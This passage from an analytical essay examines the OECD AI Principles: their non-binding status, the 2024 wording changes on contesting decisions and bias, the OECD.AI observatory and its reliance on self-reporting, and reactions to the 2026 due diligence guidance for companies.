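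### The precedent of the 1980 Privacy Guidelines

The OECD defended the principles' lack of legal force by arguing that its privacy guidelines, first adopted in 1980, were also non-binding but had still shaped national laws. Clarke accepted that the guidelines had once led the field but thought their later history weakened this argument. In his account, the OECD failed to build on them despite enormous changes in technology, and its 2013 revision "was a failure". The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention, the EU's 1995 directive and the GDPR drove developments instead. He wrote that the OECD had "again ceded dominance to the EU" with its AI principles.

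All three instruments Clarke preferred are legally binding, so his history can support both sides. A voluntary text can spread ideas early, when governments are not ready for a treaty or statute, and binding law can then take over. The OECD claimed only this kind of influence. But the precedent gives less reason to expect the AI principles to protect people on their own. It is also hard to say how much of the early influence was the OECD's, because the Council of Europe's convention came only a year after the guidelines.

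### The wording since 2024

The May 2024 revision weakened the provisions on contesting decisions and, to a lesser extent, those on bias. Both matter to people whom AI systems treat badly. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, has sent the OECD comments on AI risks and on the classification of AI systems, but its list of public statements includes none specifically on the revision.

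| Subject | 2019 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a decision | People affected should be able to understand the outcome | They should receive plain information on data sources, factors, processes "and/or" logic, "where feasible and useful" |
| Challenging a decision | People harmed should be able to challenge the outcome, using plain information on the factors and the logic | People harmed should receive information that enables them to challenge the output |
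| Bias as a risk to manage | "bias" | "harmful bias" |
| Bias in research data | "inappropriate bias" | "harmful bias" |

The 2019 text called for people challenging a decision to receive a plain account of the factors and logic behind it. This part of the text came closest to what civil society wanted. The revision moved the account to the provision on understanding, extended it to everyone affected, and added the sources of data. But a company can now withhold the account as not feasible or not useful, or explain the factors without the logic. People who challenge a decision should still receive enough information to do so, but that information no longer has to be plain or cover any specified content.

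The revision also replaced "outcome" with "output". The new word may be narrower, since a credit score is an output, while the refusal of a loan is an outcome. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks changes in digital regulation, reversed the two words in its analysis of the revision.

Adding "harmful" to the reference to bias in the risk management provision lets a company argue that a bias in its system does no damage and so needs no attention. There is a technical case for the change, because every statistical model has some bias and much of it is harmless. In the research data provision, the revision replaced one vague adjective with another. It also moved non-discrimination and equality to the front of the list of values in the second principle, which adds emphasis but no new duty.

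The current clause replaces the 2019 wording "capacity for human determination" with capacity for "human agency and oversight". The new phrase is broader, but oversight can mean watching a system without deciding anything. This capacity is still only an example of a safeguard, with the same two qualifiers, so all three of Clarke's objections still apply.

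## The OECD.AI observatory and the test of follow-up

The Recommendation does not oblige governments to act, so the OECD relied mainly on information to put it into practice. It would collect examples of national AI policy, publish them in one place and help governments learn from each other. Its main tools were an expert network, ONE AI, and the AI Policy Observatory, OECD.AI. On 26 and 27 February 2020, the OECD held the network's first meeting in Paris and launched the observatory, a little later than planned.

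### The launch of OECD.AI and ONE AI

OECD.AI is a public website. A brochure about it, the OECD's *A platform to share and shape AI policies*, divides the site into four parts:

- The AI principles, with practical guidance on applying them to follow.
- Policy areas, which bring together the OECD's work on AI in fields such as jobs, health and transport.
- Trends and data, from the OECD and outside partners.
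- Countries and initiatives, a database of national AI policies.

Audrey Plonk, who had recently joined the OECD from Intel to run its digital economy work, told VentureBeat that some of the data came from LinkedIn and its owner, Microsoft. LinkedIn supplied figures on job skills, and Microsoft supplied data on who was doing AI research and where. The OECD added its own databases and a survey of member and non-member countries.

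The OECD built the policy database with the European Commission, which had run AI Watch, its own monitoring service for Europe, since December 2018. At the launch, the European Commission (2020) counted more than 300 policies and strategies from nearly 60 countries. The two institutions agreed to keep their information consistent and planned to put AI Watch reports on the OECD site, share more data and improve how they collected it.

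Plonk described how officials in a small country writing its first AI strategy might use the site to look up what other countries had done and compare their plans with those of "like-minded peers". Makiko Yamada, a Japanese vice-minister, said at the launch that this was exactly what policymakers needed, because they have to cite comparative material from other countries when they discuss policy.

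ONE AI succeeded AIGO, the group that had scoped the principles. According to the OECD (2020), it had representatives from 30 countries, the European Commission, and the advisory bodies for business, unions, civil society and the internet's technical community. Adam Murray, an American diplomat, chaired it. The network's priorities for 2020 were a way of classifying AI systems and practical guidance on each half of the Recommendation. Its subgroups were to propose reports by the end of the year.

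Members and guests spent much of the first meeting presenting their existing work. Singapore's Yeong Zee Kin described a governance framework with a self-assessment guide for organisations. Jack Clark of OpenAI described how the company had handled its language model GPT-2. Marc Rotenberg of EPIC presented the Universal Guidelines for AI, whose bans the OECD had left out of its principles the year before.

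Murray wrote in Gupta, Ganapini and colleagues' *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* that the network was helping to "move from principle to practice" by finding tools and use cases that demonstrated responsible AI. Such examples can help governments and companies that want to follow the principles. But because the network was looking for good examples, they do not show how common good practice is.

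### No power to assess or rank

The launch documents gave the observatory no power to assess, rank or censure a country. Countries and other contributors would "share and update" the entries in the policy database, and users would draw their own comparisons. The OECD did mention monitoring, but of "collective progress" rather than of whether a particular government had kept its commitments.

The digital economy committee, which reports to the OECD Council, was formally responsible for monitoring. Governments sit on both bodies, so they were in effect reporting to each other. ONE AI, an informal group, advised the committee. A country that had done little might have a thin entry in the database, which journalists or campaigners could notice, but the OECD had no procedure for issuing a finding against that country.

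This was a reasonable design if governments mainly lacked knowledge. Plonk thought policymakers did not understand the technology very well and that "it's easy to get scared when there's a lack of information". But a government may understand a principle and still prefer to ignore it, for example because its police want to keep using a face recognition system. The observatory could offer little in that case beyond publicity.

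### Reactions to the launch

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, applauded the launch in a statement the same day. CCIA (2020) described the observatory as a public education tool and a resource for policymakers. Christian Borggreen, who led its Brussels office, said international discussion was critical for fostering innovation while keeping trust in the technology. The observatory imposed no duties on companies, so they had little reason to object to it.

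Rotenberg, who spoke for civil society at the launch, praised the OECD's work on the principles and pointed to the influence of its privacy guidelines. He also warned, as EPIC (2020) reported, that AI decision-making would profoundly affect employment, education and criminal justice, and he urged member countries to defend fundamental rights and democratic institutions. A database of government policies contains little evidence about any of this. For example, it might record that a country has a strategy for AI in the courts, but not whether defendants receive fair decisions.

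Trade unions were also represented in ONE AI through TUAC, which had asked in 2019 for representation on the observatory. Its general secretary, Pierre Habbard, spoke at the launch about what the platform should do next. Michael Sellitto of Stanford University hoped the OECD would become a "centre of gravity" for the many AI initiatives under way. Plonk described the mood as positive and said people saw both opportunities and risks that good policy could manage.

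### The observatory and international rivalry

*Decision Points in AI Governance*, a May 2020 report by Jessica Cussins Newman, includes the OECD platform as one of three case studies. Global Government Forum's *OECD AI policy unit can help bolster national standards, report finds* (2020) includes an interview with her about the report. Newman, who had defended the principles in The Hill in 2019, saw the observatory as a possible counterweight to "AI nationalism", in which countries treat AI as a race and accept lower standards to get ahead.

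Newman warned that intense competition could encourage some countries or companies to cut corners on safety and accountability. She said acting alone would also breed distrust between countries, which could contribute to the use of AI in weapons. She thought governments still wanted international co-operation, and cited strong demand for the kind of guidance, metrics and case studies the observatory could provide.

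A government that lowers its standards to win an AI race usually knows what the higher standards are, and reading about other countries' policies does not remove its reason for lowering its own. Figures on rivals' research and investment could even make it more anxious to catch up. The observatory could more plausibly help countries that already wanted common standards to agree on the details.

Newman wrote that stakeholders largely agreed on aims such as safety and transparency, but that implementation would continue to differ between "political and economic environments", even among those countries. In the short term, she wanted governments to write procurement guidelines and to test and monitor the AI they used themselves. In the long term, she hoped for strong regulation, including international law against unacceptable uses of AI, so she did not regard the observatory as a substitute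 for binding rules.

A few weeks before OECD.AI opened, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) presented *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, a paper on whether the world needed one powerful AI institution or could manage with many smaller ones. A central body could have more influence and spare poorer countries and civil society groups the cost of attending many forums. But it might take years to set up, fail to adapt as the technology changed, and block better efforts if it turned out badly.

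Their most relevant point for the OECD is the trade-off between breadth and depth. Institutions with strict rules tend to lose members, so those that want many members tend to weaken their rules. Their example is the 2015 Paris climate agreement, which negotiators weakened so that the United States could join, though it later announced its withdrawal. The OECD principles fit the same pattern. They had American support and, through the G20, some Chinese support, but the observatory has no power over countries.

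Cihon and his co-authors also noted that leading AI companies had representatives in the OECD's expert group but did not seem to give United Nations forums the same priority. They suggested empowering either the OECD observatory or a United Nations co-ordinating board to review how well the various AI institutions worked together. If chosen, the observatory would have taken on a new role, but it would have judged institutions rather than countries.

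The paper also mentions a proposal by Canada and France for an international panel on AI, which moved to the OECD after the United States vetoed it at the G7. The resulting Global Partnership on AI began in June 2020 as a forum for research and pilot projects, hosted by the OECD.

### The first surveys of implementation

An early test came in 2020, under Saudi Arabia's G20 presidency, when governments submitted examples of how they were putting the G20 AI Principles into practice. The OECD compiled them in *Examples of AI National Policies* (2020), which draws on replies from 17 of the G20's 19 countries, including China and Russia, as well as the European Commission and several guests. Each respondent could submit up to two examples for the principles and two for the recommendations to governments.

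The OECD observed that few of the policies seemed to focus mainly on safety or accountability, compared with inclusive growth or human-centred values. Many concerned research and development. Governments had chosen their own examples, so this pattern reflects what they wanted to present as much as what they were doing.

The survey also covered policies that aimed to support the principles or had "the effect of" doing so. A policy could therefore count even if its makers had never read the principles. One of the European Union's examples was its ethics guidelines for AI, which fit the principles well but were published before the OECD and the G20 adopted their texts, so they cannot be a response to either.

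An article from the Michael Dukakis Institute, an American think tank, credited the G20 for a substantial survey but noted the "considerable trust placed in country self-reporting". The institute was then home to the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which published its own ranking of 30 countries, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020), at the end of that year. The report judged national AI policies against standards including the OECD principles and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The accompanying release, Boston Global Forum's *The AI Social Contract Index, A New Report That Ranks AI Policies* (2020), reported "ambitious plans and wide disparities" on matters such as face surveillance and public participation.

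CAIDP thus did what the observatory could not, with help from people close to the OECD. Rotenberg worked on the ranking with Pam Dixon, a former member of AIGO. Commenting on a later edition in World Privacy Forum's *WPF commends CAIDP’s AI and Democratic Values Index*, Dixon stressed the need to compare strategies "on the books" with what happens "on the ground". Campaigners choose their own criteria for a ranking, and governments can dismiss it more easily than a finding by the OECD.

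### The 2024 report to ministers

In the committee's five-year report, which reached ministers in May 2024, the OECD (2024) concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but by the time of the report 41 of the 46 adherents had one and three more were writing theirs. The observatory's database had grown to 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, including 850 from adherents and the European Union. The report uses the phrase "Evidence indicates progress" for at least nine of the ten provisions.

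Most of that evidence came from the governments themselves. Twice a year the OECD invites national contact points to report new policies for the database. For the 2024 report it also sent government delegates a questionnaire asking about their difficulties and whether the principles were still relevant. Two charts of the answers, on the opportunities and risks of generative AI, are based on seventeen and seven respondents. The OECD's earlier implementation reports, in 2021 and 2023, also relied heavily on the database.

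A count of initiatives measures activity, and the initiatives vary widely. Under inclusive growth, the examples range from a French programme that helps small firms adopt AI to a British online survey with just over 400 responses. Some examples predate the Recommendation, such as the 2016 French law and the GDPR cited in the section on transparency.

The growth in national strategies has other possible causes. EU member states, which made up more than half of the adherents by 2024, had committed to adopting strategies under the Commission's 2018 plan for AI. Many governments would probably have written a strategy in these years anyway, given how quickly AI was advancing. Neither the database nor the questionnaire can separate the OECD's influence from these pressures.

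The report is more convincing where governments admitted problems. Some found the principles too general to turn easily into practical measures, which supports the earlier charge of vagueness. Others lacked technical knowledge or money. Some asked the OECD to set up monitoring and benchmarking, so at least a few adherents wanted closer scrutiny than the observatory provided. The OECD was also preparing reviews of AI policy in Germany and Egypt.

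The OECD itself identified weak spots in the follow-up. Governments had issued mainly non-binding guidelines under the principle on human rights and fairness. The OECD said that efforts to track AI's effect on jobs, a central concern of the unions in 2019, "appear limited to date", and it called for more regulation to promote trustworthy AI at work. Few countries had a system for evaluating their AI strategy.

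By 2024 the OECD had started tracking harm from AI systems through its AI Incidents Monitor, which uses international media reports and so does not depend on governments for evidence. The OECD called the monitor a "reality check" for its work on incident reporting, but acknowledged that many incidents never become public. The monitor addresses Rotenberg's concerns more closely than a list of policies does, but it does not test whether a country has followed the Recommendation.

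### Uptake in law

The OECD's clearest influence is on how others define and classify AI. The 2024 report lists several texts that use OECD material:

| Text | What it took, by the OECD's account | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The 2023 definition of an AI system | Binding law |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | The 2023 definition of an AI system | Binding on countries that ratify it |
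| AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST | The OECD's classification of AI systems | Voluntary |
| National AI strategies of Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Turkey | Some or all of the principles | Government policy |

The NIST example traces back to the first ONE AI meeting, where classification was one of the priorities. The OECD published the finished framework in 2022. This was a practical result for the expert network, though the framework addressed how to describe AI systems rather than how to treat people fairly.

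The shared definition also matters because it helps decide which systems a law covers. A company that sells in several countries benefits if those countries' laws use the same test. The OECD, in turn, replaced the word "real" with "physical" in the definition partly to match other international texts.

But a definition imposes no duties. Under the AI Act, an employer's recruitment software may count as high-risk, which brings legal requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight. A supplier that adds a human check to meet those requirements has changed its conduct because of EU law. The OECD could claim part of the credit if its principles had shaped the requirements, and it wrote in 2024 that countries had begun "codifying" the principles in binding rules. Yet in its 2020 report for the G20, the OECD had named the EU's ethics guidelines as an input to a possible legal framework.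 Those guidelines largely overlap with the OECD principles, so the Act's resemblance to the principles does not show where its duties came from.

The same caution applies to national strategies that cite the principles. A citation shows that officials knew the text and found it useful to mention. Evidence that the Recommendation changed conduct would be, for example, a public agency withdrawing a system or a bank starting to explain its refusals because of it. The 2024 report includes firm measures, such as a Dutch requirement for public authorities to assess an algorithm's effect on fundamental rights, but it does not show that the Dutch government would have acted differently without the OECD.

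### The 2026 guidance for companies

In February 2026, almost seven years after the Council asked for practical guidance, the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The voluntary guidance is meant to help companies apply both the AI principles and the OECD's older guidelines for multinational enterprises. Due diligence here means that a company looks for harm it might cause or contribute to, and acts to prevent it. G&Institute's *An Update on Global Regulations and New Enterprise Guidance by OECD* describes a six-step process that covers the whole supply chain, from mining minerals to the effects on users.

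TUAC had supported the project from the start but was disappointed with the result. Its statement on the day of publication, *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, objected that the OECD had explicitly chosen not to discuss specific risks. TUAC had expected concrete actions with clear examples, and called the document "little more than a collection of broadly available information". It found no reference to the risks that AI poses to people at work, or to the role of collective bargaining. Under the guidance, companies should inform and consult those affected, but it did not mention involving them in monitoring risks or deciding how to respond.

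AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), from the Australian government body that promotes the OECD's guidelines for multinationals, was more favourable, calling the guidance the most comprehensive available on managing AI risks. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, shared TUAC's disappointment that the guidance did not identify the risks to people and the environment, but thought it useful that the OECD had applied its "risk-based approach" to AI. This praise is consistent with TUAC's complaint, because a company can put the most serious risks first without an OECD list of what they are likely to be.

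A general process suits many kinds of company and will not date as quickly as a list of current dangers. TUAC's objection is still strong, because specific recommendations would have let unions compare a company's practice with the OECD's standard and press it to close the gap. As it is, a company might work through all six steps and overlook the strain that monitoring software puts on its staff, and a union would have no passage on that risk to cite.
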